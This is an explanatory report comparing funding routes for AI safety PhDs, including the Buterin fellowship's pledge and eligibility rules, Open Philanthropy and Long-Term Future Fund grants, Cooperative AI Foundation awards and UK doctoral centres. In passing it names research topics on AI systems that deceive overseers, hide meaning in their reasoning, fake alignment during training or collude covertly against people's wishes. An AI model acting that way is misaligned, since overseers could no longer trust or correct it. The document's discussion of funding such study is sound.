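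*Jay Bailey's Shortform* describes a different kind of voluntary promise. While considering a job on the safety team of a leading AI company, Bailey promised to donate any pay above what a less lucrative job would have offered. Bailey reasoned that most safety researchers who join these companies probably think they are less swayed by incentives than other people, and that they cannot all be right.

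Bailey's rule removes the whole financial gain over the other job at any salary but never leaves the researcher worse off than in that job, whereas the Buterin pledge can. If the fellow in the example could have earned $150,000 elsewhere, the fellow would give up $50,200 of gross pay under Bailey's rule and $100,100 under the pledge. If the alternative were an $80,000 postdoctoral position, the fellow would give up $120,200 under Bailey's rule, more than under the pledge.

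### The argument about working at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute describes its goal as a community of researchers "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher with a salary and stock from an AI company has reasons to avoid questions that might embarrass it, play down bad results or oppose rules that would lower its share price. Students who hope for such a job may feel some of the same pressure when they choose a thesis topic. The pledge makes the job less lucrative, which should weaken that pressure during the PhD. Those who join a company still have a conflict of interest, since they keep half of their stock and depend on the company for promotion.

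The pledge exempts companies that push for binding regulation. The institute's view of which companies deserve help explains this exemption better than a concern about conflicts of interest, because employees of exempt companies have just as large a stake in their employer's success. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. One wants its own company or country to reach superintelligence first and safely, while the other wants nobody to race. He wrote that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments and the second favours binding standards like those for medicines. These positions match the pledge's two conditions almost exactly, although the essay does not discuss the fellowship.

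Tegmark also reported that someone at a leading AI company would have signed a 2025 public statement against racing to superintelligence but feared the professional consequences, which is the kind of pressure the institute worries about. An OpenAI employee replied in the comments that nobody there should feel intimidated and that, as far as the employee knew, colleagues who had signed a petition for an earlier AI safety bill had faced no pushback. Both accounts are anecdotes and may concern different companies. Even if nobody punishes dissent, employees can censor themselves because they expect punishment.

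The institute's further claim, that even safety work at these companies does net harm, needs a separate argument, and the pledge does not supply one. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gave four reasons for a similar position:

- Safety researchers cannot keep up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
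- Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable.
- Methods for inspecting and controlling models help companies turn them into useful products.
- Studying a dangerous ability inside a company can give colleagues ideas for building it.

The second and third reasons are strongest for work that makes a model more reliable, since customers want reliability too. They are weaker for someone who tests whether a model is dangerous and argues for delaying its release. The pledge applies equally to both jobs and to a job training the next model.

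Defenders of safety jobs reply that if these companies build powerful AI, someone inside them has to know how to make it safe. Outsiders may lack access to the newest models and have no say in release decisions. If safety-minded researchers don't take these jobs, a company can hire people who care less about the risk, or leave the posts empty. One commenter on Tegmark's essay argued for seeking global coordination while also investing in safety in case coordination fails, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. On that view, a former fellow could sensibly join such a developer's safety team.

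Opponents of lab jobs answer that talented, idealistic people support a company by joining it, and that a safety team with little influence may be mostly ceremonial. Some defenders accept that this can happen but still see value in having people inside who know what the company is doing. These exchanges were about lab jobs in general, not the Buterin pledge.

Much of the disagreement is about how much difference one more safety researcher makes at a company. The pledge discourages some of the most useful work a fellow could do if safety staff can delay a dangerous release or improve how a company trains its models. But if they mainly help the company build faster and look responsible, the institute has good reason not to train people for those jobs. The answer probably varies by company and job, which is an argument against one rule for all of them.

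In the salary example, the donation of $100,100 a year would pay for two and a half PhD stipends of $40,000, so a fellow who joined a company anyway could support more safety research elsewhere if the institute agreed on the charity.

The pledge may also change who applies. Students who already plan to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind have a reason to look for other funding, while those who want an academic career give up nothing. If fewer fellows from the later classes join AI companies, the reason could be that different students applied, not that the pledge changed anyone's plans.

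### Why there were no applications in fall 2026

The Future of Life Institute's most recent PhD call closed on 21 November 2025. The institute then announced that it would not accept applications in fall 2026. According to its *Fellowships* page, this decision covers the technical PhD, postdoctoral and US–China awards.

The institute said only that it was pausing the fellowship to think about the programme and "reassess its direction for the future". It did not mention a shortage of money, weak applications, the employment pledge or the speed of AI progress. In the same notice it praised the fellows for advancing research and joining leading institutions, so it did not present the pause as a response to failure.

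The notice was still up in November 2026, with no date for a new call. In earlier rounds, students applied in the autumn to join the following year's class, so there will be no class of 2027 unless the institute opens a call outside its usual schedule. The announcement concerns new applications and does not mention any cut to existing awards. A student who began a five-year fellowship in 2026 could have funding until 2031.

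## What counts as safety research when a fellowship is awarded?

The two large programmes defined safety research differently. The Future of Life Institute uses a strict definition, requiring the proposed research itself to aim at existential safety. Open Philanthropy used a broad one. It accepted strong machine learning researchers who cared about AI's long-term effects, whatever they were working on at the time, so even an obvious choice for its fellowship could be ineligible for the institute's.

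### The strict definition

The Future of Life Institute funds analysis of how AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could make one less likely. A student could list technical problems and argue that solving them would lower the risk. Arguing that an existing list is misguided also counts. A student could also identify a property of AI systems that makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and devise a way to measure it.

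The institute also funds technical research that, if successful, could help reduce the risk from very powerful AI to extremely low levels. Its examples include giving AI systems goals that do not encourage them to deceive their overseers or hoard resources, protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, and building benchmarks for problems that earlier analysis has identified as important. Interpretability research qualifies only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. A tool that explains why a bank's model refused a loan might not meet this standard, even if it is good interpretability research.

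The institute calls research on smaller harms valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Its two examples are preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles and preventing racial bias in software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It also excludes research that makes AI more competent in general, such as improving generative models. Any of this work can still qualify if it is part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it "to minimize existential risk".

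Because of this exception, reviewers have to judge the plan as well as the topic. Two students could propose the same experiments on biased software, and only the one who convincingly explained how the results would help with far more powerful systems would qualify.

Others use "AI safety" much more broadly. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied the term to self-driving cars as well as superintelligence, and treated existential safety as an extreme special case. OpenAI (2026) listed ethics and privacy-preserving methods among the priorities for its own Safety Fellowship. A student working on either topic would need a plan of the kind described above to win a Buterin fellowship.

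### The broad definition

UCSB GradPost reported a "broad mandate" under which fellows could study any topic in AI. Open Philanthropy published a list of example topics centred on alignment, most of which involved learning what people want, making systems reliable in new situations, or understanding how models work. But it also encouraged applications on other topics and expected fellows to find promising directions it had not listed.

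In a 2019 forum discussion about whether funders should offer more scholarships for safety PhDs, one user counted the fellows among the young safety researchers whom funders already supported. Catherine Olsson replied that most fellows were not early-career safety researchers, but declined to set out Open Philanthropy's full case for the programme. The user responded that the justification for funding the fellows must then be quite different, and dropped them from the comparison.

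The user had a point. If the fellows were not expected to work on safety, the roughly $9 million that Open Philanthropy set aside for them should not all be counted as spending on safety PhDs. The programme might still have helped safety by drawing some fellows into the field later or by raising the field's prestige, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### Three proposals under each definition

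Open Philanthropy's biographies of its fellows describe research interests rather than formal proposals, but treating three of these interests as proposals makes it possible to compare the two definitions.

**Safe learning for robots.** Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely by themselves in uncertain surroundings, according to Open Philanthropy's 2018 announcement. This requires new methods of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) that respect the robot's physical limits and come with theoretical guarantees of safety.

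Keeping a robot from causing accidents resembles the institute's example of preventing vehicle collisions, so this project would not count automatically. Berkenkamp could argue that very powerful AI will need guarantees too. Critch calculated that a risky operation repeated a million times must be about 99.99994% safe each time to have even a 55% chance of never ending in disaster. Ordinary testing can hardly establish such a figure, but a proof might. However, a guarantee for a robot usually depends on assumptions about its physics, and a convincing plan would have to address the lack of comparable equations for how a powerful AI system would affect a society.

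**Games with hidden information.** Noam Brown used game theory to build AI that reasons strategically in games like poker, where players lack some information. The institute's list of work that does not automatically count as safety research includes "creating agents that can optimize objectives in partially observable environments", which comes close to describing a poker program. Brown would have needed to give the research another purpose, for example by modeling oversight as a game between a human monitor and an AI system whose intentions the monitor cannot see.

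**Learned reward functions.** A reward function scores an AI system's behaviour during training. For many tasks nobody can write down the right scores, so researchers train a model to infer them from people's choices or ratings. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that Adam Gleave had developed methods for checking learned reward functions, including a way to measure the distance between two of them, and that Erik Jenner had studied their mathematical structure and how to interpret them.

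This work fits the institute's example of giving AI systems safe objectives. Jenner also wanted methods that would work for arbitrarily powerful AI, which links the work to existential risk. The institute funded Jenner. A student who used similar methods to predict which films people enjoy would have a much weaker case.

Open Philanthropy funded all four of these researchers, and none of their topics was a bar.

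Funders with narrow definitions can also disagree with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that offers PhD fellowships for research on cooperation problems involving AI, generally does not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, which rules out much of the research on learned reward functions. It is most interested in agents with different objectives. Poker players have different objectives, but Brown would still have had to show how the work could benefit society on a large scale.

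Critch's essay scores each research area out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety. Critch calls these scores entirely subjective. The table uses the score for the area closest to each proposal.

| Proposal | Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy | Cooperative AI Foundation | Critch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe learning for robots | Only with a plan to reduce existential risk | Eligible | Off topic | 1 (robustness) to 4 (avoiding side effects) |
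| Games with hidden information | Only with a plan to reduce existential risk | Eligible | On topic if it aims at large-scale benefit | 2 |
| Learned reward functions | Counts if it aims at preventing dangerous behaviour | Eligible | Usually off topic | 1 |

The verdicts for the institute and the foundation are inferences from their published rules, apart from the institute's award to Jenner.

Critch and the institute both want to prevent existential catastrophes, but they disagree most about the proposal that best fits the institute's definition. Critch expected companies to use preference learning, which includes learned reward functions, mainly to build products and advertisements that people like. He thought progress in alignment would then bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. The commercial part of his forecast held up well. Two years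 later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on human ratings.

Critch gave research on fairness 6 out of 10, even though the institute uses biased software as an example of work outside its scope. Critch argued that by showing companies can meet demands for fairness, researchers make it easier for governments to make other demands of AI developers. A student who agrees with Critch could still apply to the institute with a thesis arguing that the field has the wrong priorities.

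### What a strict definition can get wrong

Students often apply before they know much about AI safety. Few fellows in Open Philanthropy's early classes were mainly interested in alignment. If the fellowship had defined safety research strictly, many of the others would have had to change their topic or explain how it could reduce existential risk, and some strong researchers might not have applied.

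Later experience gives some reason to worry about losing them. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers had moved into safety in recent years and produced impactful work. It invited applications even from people who had barely thought about the listed topics. If good researchers often switch, a student's topic at the start of a PhD is a poor predictor of what they will work on ten years later.

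The institute's rules let current students use the fellowship to switch into existential safety, and applicants do not need a record in the field. But they must commit to it in advance, which excludes students who are curious but undecided. A fellowship may change those students' careers the most.

A strict definition also rewards students for relabelling their work. A five-year award can be worth over half a million dollars, and adding a paragraph about existential risk to an existing project takes almost no effort. Suppose that 100 students apply and 20 of them intend to work on existential safety. If reviewers accept 90% of those 20 and 25% of the other 80, they accept 18 students who intend to do this work and 20 who do not. Ranking these 38 by academic record would not separate the two groups.

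Reviewers can make it harder to relabel other work as safety research by asking whether the experiments would change if the student deleted the paragraph about existential risk. If they wouldn't, the plan for reducing that risk probably didn't shape the research. Writing such a plan can also improve the research, since a student who takes it seriously may find a more useful experiment.

A broad definition does not remove the problem, since applicants can exaggerate their interest in AI's long-term effects just as easily.

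The third danger is that a funder fixes the research agenda too early. The institute's two categories have kept the same wording since *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), although AI has changed a great deal. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was looking for research on whether language models hide meaning in their written reasoning and whether they pretend to share their developers' aims during training. A list of approved topics from 2021 could easily have missed both.

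The institute mostly avoids this by defining the goal and leaving the methods open. Both of those newer topics concern AI that might deceive its overseers, so they easily fit the old wording. Exploratory research is harder to accommodate. A student who suspects that everyone has misunderstood the problem may need a year or two to describe a better approach, and will struggle to write as persuasive a research statement as someone with a well-defined project.

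### What a broad definition can get wrong

A funder that defines safety research broadly may pay for ordinary machine learning. For example, a student with a funded place, a mainstream topic and a sincere interest in AI's future could have met Open Philanthropy's criteria and then continued the same research.

The funder may also pay for research that makes AI more capable. Brown's work gave AI new strategic abilities, and Aidan Gomez, chosen in 2019, wanted to build much larger neural networks. Anyone who thinks AI's abilities are already growing faster than people's ability to control it could see such awards as harmful.

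Defenders can plausibly reply that these students would have done the same research anyway, since most fellows were already enrolled and many had other funding. But if the fellowship did not change what they worked on, it added no safety research during the award, so any benefit would have to come from their later work or their influence on colleagues.

A strict definition only partly protects against speeding up AI. If Critch is right about learned reward functions, the proposal that most easily meets the institute's definition is also the one companies can most easily turn into products.

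The best argument for the broad definition is that a funder should choose people rather than projects, because the projects will change. Open Philanthropy described its basic aim as helping excellent researchers decide for themselves which work was most valuable. If a student has good judgement and cares about the outcome, the funder does not need to know in advance which problem will matter in five years. Longview takes a similar approach in its *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, which support research on whether AI systems could have feelings. It asks applicants for possible research directions mainly to assess them as researchers, and does not aim to fund specific proposals.

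Choosing people rather than projects has its own weaknesses. Reviewers may rely on letters from researchers they know, and even thoughtful students face pressure to publish papers that conferences will accept and future employers will value. Freedom to choose a topic helps less if those pressures push students toward mainstream machine learning.

The Cooperative AI Foundation combines the two approaches by restricting the field and using the proposal as evidence about the student. Its main criterion is whether the applicant could do important, high-quality research on cooperative AI during and after the PhD, which it judges from the proposal and the applicant's experience, skills and career aims.

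Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which was also open to graduate students, was much more specific than its old fellowship. Open Philanthropy prioritised 21 research areas and warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its main concerns, which were keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control and finding safety methods that would still work on far more capable systems. The grants described in the call ranged from research expenses and single projects to new academic labs and whole research organisations, but did not include PhD fellowships, so its narrower scope does not show that Open Philanthropy regretted the broad fellowship. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list favoured areas its own evaluators knew well, a bias that any funder with a topic list is likely to share.

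### Enforcing a definition for five years

A five-year award will outlast many research plans. *Welcome to Apply* (2023), a forum post by participants in the Buterin programme, gives the fullest account of how the institute meant to handle this. Students who changed advisor needed a new confirmation of support for existential safety research, and those with several advisors needed one from each. First-year students who had not settled on an advisor needed confirmation from only one professor. A short annual progress report had to show that the student still met the conditions.

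The institute set a stricter condition for its postdoctoral award. According to mmfli, the award lasted three years, and the institute renewed it each year only if the progress report was satisfactory. The institute's current page for PhD students does not mention annual reports or confirmations from advisors, but the institute may still require them in its agreements with fellows.

These checks would catch a student who left AI research, or whose new advisor refused to support safety work. Gradual drift is harder to spot. A student might start by looking for signs of deception inside a model and end up using the same tools to make it more accurate, while describing the project in the same words every July. The advisor has little reason to object, because the fellowship covers costs that would otherwise come out of the advisor's own grants.

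The institute could also look at what fellows publish, but it would have to decide how strictly to apply the definition. Its fellowship page lists, among the programme's results, papers on political bias in language models and on how countries moderate online content. Neither topic has an obvious link to existential risk. The papers come from the lab of Zhijing Jin, one of the first fellows, who is now a professor, so the fellowship may not have paid for them.

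Open Philanthropy had far fewer rules to enforce. Bergal mentioned no check on fellows' topics in the 2021 call. A fellow who moved from studying fairness to building larger models would not have broken any published rule.

The Cooperative AI Foundation renews its fellowships each year as long as the student still works on cooperative AI, even if the project no longer matches the original proposal. This rule is easier to apply than the institute's, because a reviewer can usually tell from a paper whether it concerns several agents with different goals. Whether research counts as existential safety depends on its purpose, which can differ between two papers with identical experiments.

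Even when a funder is sure that a student has left the field, stopping the money is harsh because the student would need an assistantship at short notice. The funder may therefore prefer to accept a doubtful report. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, a separate programme for people early in their careers, let fellows who lost interest in its goals leave at any time, keep three more months of funding and return the rest of that year's money. A PhD funder could similarly offer to pay until the end of the academic year. This would give the student and advisor time to find other support and make it less tempting to describe the new work as safety research.

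## What can smaller grants and partial fellowships do for a PhD student?

Many PhD students need much less than a full fellowship. A student may have a place and a stipend but no money to rent computing power, or may want a term free of teaching to finish a paper. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism grantmaking programme EA Funds, made grants for needs like these from 2017 until it closed in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation still runs a partial PhD fellowship, and a few technology companies offer doctoral awards that are not specifically for safety.

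### How the Long-Term Future Fund judged a request

Students could apply to EA Funds at any time with a budget and a description of their plans. It considered requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report, if a student did not want a public record of the grant, the fund could make it anonymous or pass the request to a private donor.

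At the Long-Term Future Fund, one fund manager investigated each application. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that it mostly relied on people who spent the rest of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Adam Gleave, who assessed some of the doctoral grants, was still doing a PhD at the time.

Fund managers explicitly calculated costs and benefits for perhaps 5% to 20% of grants. More often, one of them compared the request with a break-even grant, one only just worth making. If a break-even grant cost $10,000 and a student asked for $25,000, the fund manager would ask whether two grants like the student's would do more good than five break-even grants, which would also cost $50,000.

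When fund managers disagreed, they could vote on the grant. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote that the fund leaned towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral. The fund expected its biggest successes to come from grants that somebody loved rather than grants everyone found acceptable.

The fund manager also checked the budget, and the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. For living costs, a common starting point was 70% of what the applicant could earn from similar work in industry, which could make independent research pay better than a PhD. Logan Smith, an independent researcher, received $40,000 every six months, twice a Buterin fellow's stipend over the same period. However, independent researchers have to cover costs such as health insurance that a university or employer might otherwise pay.

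Approval did not guarantee payment. In the eleven months to March 2024, the fund recommended $6.3 million in grants but paid out $5.4 million. Grants also became harder to win. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* that the fund had accepted 37.4% of applications since January 2022. Over the next eleven months, the rate fell to 19.3%.

### What PhD students received

The figures below come from three payout reports covering the second half of 2021 to March 2024, since the fund did not publish a separate list of doctoral grants. They include AI-related grants whose descriptions mention a PhD, a DPhil (Oxford's name for the degree) or a dissertation.

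At least 18 of the roughly 500 grants were of this kind. They ranged from $1,100 to $139,000, with a median of about $9,800, and totaled $569,313, about 3% of what the fund paid out over the period.

| Purpose | Grants | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition or living costs for a large part of a degree | 5 | $50,000–$139,000 | $408,305 |
| Relief from teaching or other tasks | 2 | $20,000–$64,000 | $84,000 |
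| Gap in a stipend | 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Preparation before a PhD | 2 | $1,100–$17,220 | $18,320 |
| General support, or purpose unclear | 8 | $2,305–$11,579 | $50,688 |

The descriptions are often only a few words long, so some grants may be in the wrong row, and two might not belong in the table at all. The fund described one, for $6,500, only as support for a PhD programme. The other, the largest grant, paid for a dissertation on what limits AI research, but its description does not name the degree. Leaving out both would not change the median. The real number of doctoral grants is probably higher, because many descriptions do not mention whether the grantee was a student, and some grantees asked the fund to leave them out of its reports.

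The clearest case for a one-off grant was Chad DeChant, a final-year student at Columbia who would not need the money again the following year. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that DeChant had changed advisor to work on AI agents that accurately report their own actions. The new advisor had no grant to pay for this, so the fund gave DeChant $90,000 to finish the PhD.

The fund was less sure about paying students to stop teaching. David Reber, also at Columbia, received $20,000 to hand off other tasks and spend the time reading about AI safety and finding mentors. But the fund declined to pay for Reber to stop teaching, which it thought was probably useful experience at that stage. It was also unsure about the value of Reber's research so far. A year later, it paid Daniel Herrmann $64,000 to teach less and spend more time on a PhD on embedded agency, the study of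 how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

Other grants covered only part of the cost of a degree. One student finishing a PhD in AI governance received $8,000 because a low stipend did not cover living costs in an expensive place. Hunar Batra received $66,046 for a year of fees and living costs at Oxford. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year at the University of Waterloo, and about two-thirds of it went to tuition.

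The fund also paid for researchers' computing and travel, though none of the 18 grants was explicitly for these alone. Joshua Clymer spent $1,500 renting processors to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Clymer and colleagues found that they often do not, and published a benchmark. Smitha Milli, a member of Open Philanthropy's 2019 class, received $1,500 to attend an AI safety symposium at Oxford.

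Some grants helped people prepare for a PhD. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford. The fund managers thought Mukobi was more self-directed than most recent graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and that a university offered more social support than independent research. Mukobi graduated early, without needing the whole grant, and was admitted to four of six PhD programmes.

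At least three people the fund supported later won PhD fellowships. Lisa Thiergart and Kristy Loke joined the Future of Life Institute's classes of 2026, and Hannah Erlebach joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's class of 2025. The early grants may have given them research to show, but these funders look for similar people, so all three might have won their fellowships anyway.

### What replaced the fund

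EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. The fund no longer accepts applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Its managers decided to step back, partly because they had other work that seemed more valuable and partly because other funders had entered the field. The fund also described legal friction at the charity that housed it, where some of the grants its lead was most excited about, including some to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk.

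The fund set aside roughly $2.8 million of its remaining $3.7 million or so for existing applications and other projects within its scope, and $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor accepts applications all year, including from individuals, and expects most grants to be below $150,000, but its main aim is to help new organisations start. EA Funds' announcement mentioned a PhD only as one of the "safer options" that people might choose if funding for their project came too late. A student could fit the new fund's aims with a new research project, but would probably have a weaker case for help with rent.

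Much of the remaining $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same applications. It also makes grants to individuals and plans to hold a round about every three months. Students can also apply to Coefficient Giving's career development programme, which, unlike the successor fund, explicitly covers graduate study.

### Open Philanthropy's one-off scholarships

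Open Philanthropy sometimes paid for individual degrees outside its AI fellowship. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, a copy of the grant record. That is just under $40,000 a year for each student, including tuition, living costs and travel, which would not cover a place at a university as expensive as MIT. According to the record, exchange rates could change the total, so at least one of the students probably studied outside the United States.

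Ethan Alley received a much larger scholarship for a PhD at MIT. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Scholarships* puts it at about $547,800 over four years, or $137,000 a year. That total overstates the cost of the degree because it includes later funding for self-study and pandemic preparedness projects. Open Philanthropy awarded the scholarship in 2019 as part of its work on global catastrophic risks in general, not AI, so it isn't spending on AI safety PhDs specifically.

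In both cases, Open Philanthropy wanted to support "value-aligned" researchers, meaning people who shared its aims. It did not use that term in the four criteria for its fellowship.

### A partial fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship was more generous in its first round than it is now. The foundation offered every fellow up to $40,000 a year for living costs and said it would also pay tuition if needed. If a student already had a stipend, the foundation paid the difference, so a fellow with $25,000 from a university would get another $15,000.

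For the class of 2026, the foundation divided the award in two. All fellows receive annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, plus invitations to events and money to travel to them. A smaller group, called Scholars, also receives up to $40,000 a year for living costs for up to three years. The listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* also mentions early access to new AI models where available, and says the award does not cover tuition. An AI system wrote that listing, so applicants should check these details with the foundation.

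| Class | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 177 | 16 | 9.0% | Learning to cooperate from recorded data; deception among AI agents; fair collective decisions |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | Covert coordination; detecting collusion; building consensus |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first class of fellows, announced in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, included many students of game theory and of how several AI agents learn together. Claude Formanek, at the University of Cape Town, studies how agents can learn to cooperate from existing data, which matters where live experiments are impractical. Carter Blair works on AI tools for citizens' discussions and on democratic ways to decide what AI systems should value. One fellow, Chandler Smith, was already a research engineer at the foundation, though outside experts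 also helped assess the applications.

Several of the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows study how AI agents might work together against people's wishes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one fellow's project on the internal mechanisms that let agents coordinate in secret. Another fellow plans to simulate a research laboratory staffed by AI agents, with decoy agents that test whether the others will collude. At least four of the 14 fellows had not yet started a PhD.

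The Scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which implies two or three people out of 240 applications. Even if three Scholars each drew the maximum for three years, they would cost $360,000, about as much as three years of one full fellowship at MIT. The foundation can therefore support a whole class for far less than a programme that pays everyone's stipend and tuition, but it has less influence over whether most of its fellows can afford a PhD.

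A partial fellowship suits students like Annie Ulichney, a 2026 fellow at Berkeley who already had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. For them, the computing budget and contacts may be worth more than a second stipend. The budget can also pay for experiments that an advisor's grant does not cover.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* lists a research community and budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, but not living costs. Students who need a stipend may want to check whether the foundation is still choosing Scholars. Applications for the next class are open until 20 December 2026.

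### Doctoral awards from AI companies

Google's PhD Fellowship lasts up to two years and pays $85,000 a year, according to Boston University. Of this, $70,000 goes towards tuition and fees, and $15,000 covers living expenses, travel and equipment. The fellow also gets a mentor at Google. At MIT's 2026–27 prices, the award would cover tuition, but another source would have to pay at least $37,764 of the standard stipend. A Cooperative AI Scholar gets help with living costs but not tuition.

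Students at Boston University must go through the university's internal selection rather than apply to Google directly. Apple also relies on nominations for its AI and machine learning award, which covers full tuition and fees. Apple pays the university at the start of each academic year if the student is still enrolled full-time, according to UC San Diego's *Apple Scholars in AI/ML Fellowship*. Applicants may not hold another full fellowship from a company, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship 2026*.

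Neither award is specifically for safety research. Either might go to a student who works on robustness or interpretability, or to one who only aims to make models more capable. Taking money from a company also raises the same worry about conflicts of interest that led to the Buterin pledge, although a two-year award creates a weaker tie than a salary and stock.

OpenAI offered a fellowship to graduate students working on alignment in 2023–24 and does not appear to have run it again. It has since opened a Safety Fellowship for 2026–27. Foxxe Labs' *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026–2027 Opens Applications as AI Safety Research Becomes Mission-Critical* presents this as a route into safety research for international candidates. From that description, the new program does not sound like a replacement that pays for doctorates.

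### One fellowship or ten small grants?

Suppose that a funder has $250,000 and that the students' universities waive tuition. The funder could support one student for five years, with a $40,000 stipend and a $10,000 research fund each year, or make ten grants of $25,000, each supporting a student for half a year at the same rate. Either way, the funder pays for five years of students' time in total.

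The benefit depends on how much of that time students would otherwise have spent outside safety research. The table compares two groups of students, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Students' situation | New safety research from one fellowship | New safety research from ten grants |
|---|---|---|
| They have a safety advisor and a stipend, but must sometimes teach | 20% of 5 years = 1 year | 50% of 5 years = 2.5 years |
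| They can only get paid to work on an unrelated project | 80% of 5 years = 4 years | 10% of 5 years = 0.5 years |

Students in the first group would do safety research for most of their degree anyway. A five-year fellowship frees them from teaching that would have taken about a fifth of their time. The small grants do more because the funder can time them for the terms when teaching would have taken half of the students' time.

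In the second group, an advisor is unlikely to let a student take six months away from a project. The example assumes that one student in ten manages it. A full fellowship lets the student choose a different project, or a different advisor, from the start.

The fellowship looks worse where tuition is high. At MIT, $250,000 pays for only a little over two years of a full fellowship. That would add less than half a year of safety research in the first case and about 1.7 years in the second, which is still more than the small grants would add there.

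The example counts only research done during the grant. A small grant could have a much longer effect if it kept someone like DeChant from leaving without a degree, and that one grant might be worth more than the other nine. A fellowship could have a lasting effect too, if it persuaded a strong student to enter the field. Ten grants also let a funder see how ten people work and then support the best of them again.

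Ten small grants may not take much more effort to review than one fellowship. At the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate of 19.3%, making ten grants would mean handling about 52 applications. Open Philanthropy handled about 37 for each AI fellow it chose in its first four rounds. The funder would still have to arrange and monitor ten payments instead of one.

### The risks of relying on small grants

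Most of these grants cover only months of a multi-year PhD. A student with one year of funding cannot promise a new advisor that the money will continue, so the advisor may still want the student to work on an existing grant. Even a Scholar's three years of funding would run out before the end of a typical American doctorate.

The student therefore has to keep applying. Francis Rhys Ward, a PhD student at Imperial College London, received two grants seven months apart, for $6,350 and $2,305. If a student has an 80% chance of renewing a one-year grant each time, the chance of getting all four renewals needed for a five-year degree is 41%. Waiting is also a problem. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, but one applicant that year was still waiting after about four months and had sent two emails without getting a reply.

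University rules can greatly reduce how much a student gains from a grant. MIT caps stipends, so a doctoral fellow on the standard rate could accept only about $7,900 more for living costs. If a funder gave that student $25,000 as a stipend, most of it would replace money from MIT or the advisor. The student would benefit more if the funder paid for computing or travel instead. A top-up to $40,000 would also add nothing for a student at MIT, where the stipend is already at least that high.

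Some universities do not let students combine partial awards. The Cooperative AI Foundation handles these cases individually and asks each university to confirm the student's enrolment and existing stipend. Students should ask their department about a top-up before they apply, since they may have to report it anyway.

Taxes reduce some grants further. In the United States, scholarship money that a degree student spends on tuition and required fees is generally tax-free, but money for living costs is taxable. A $15,000 top-up taxed at 12% would leave the student $13,200. Tax rules differ between countries, and a student on a visa may face other rules.

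Finally, many of these grants depend on the same few donors. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. When funding fell at the end of that year, the fund raised its standards to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. By the following summer, it had put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met the higher standard. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. A student who combines several small awards may have less protection from funding cuts than the number of funders suggests.

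## How do governments fund doctoral training in safe AI?

Governments more often fund safety PhDs by giving a university a grant to recruit and teach a group of students, whereas private funders usually choose individual students. Britain has funded two centres this way. The Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), at King's College London and Imperial College London, took its first students in 2019. SAINTS (Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems) started at the University of York in 2024 and plans to train 60 people. That is more than the 53 who have won an Open Philanthropy or Buterin fellowship, although both centres define safety much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does.

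### How a Centre for Doctoral Training works

A university first has to win the centre in a national competition. For its 2023 round of AI centres, UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to submit full proposals, on subjects ranging from safety to music and offshore energy. These included York's team, which won, and a team from King's, which proposed a centre in safe, trusted and responsible AI called STaR-AI. The college now runs STaR-AI as one of its own prize programmes (King's College London, *STaR-AI*), which suggests that the bid did not win a grant.

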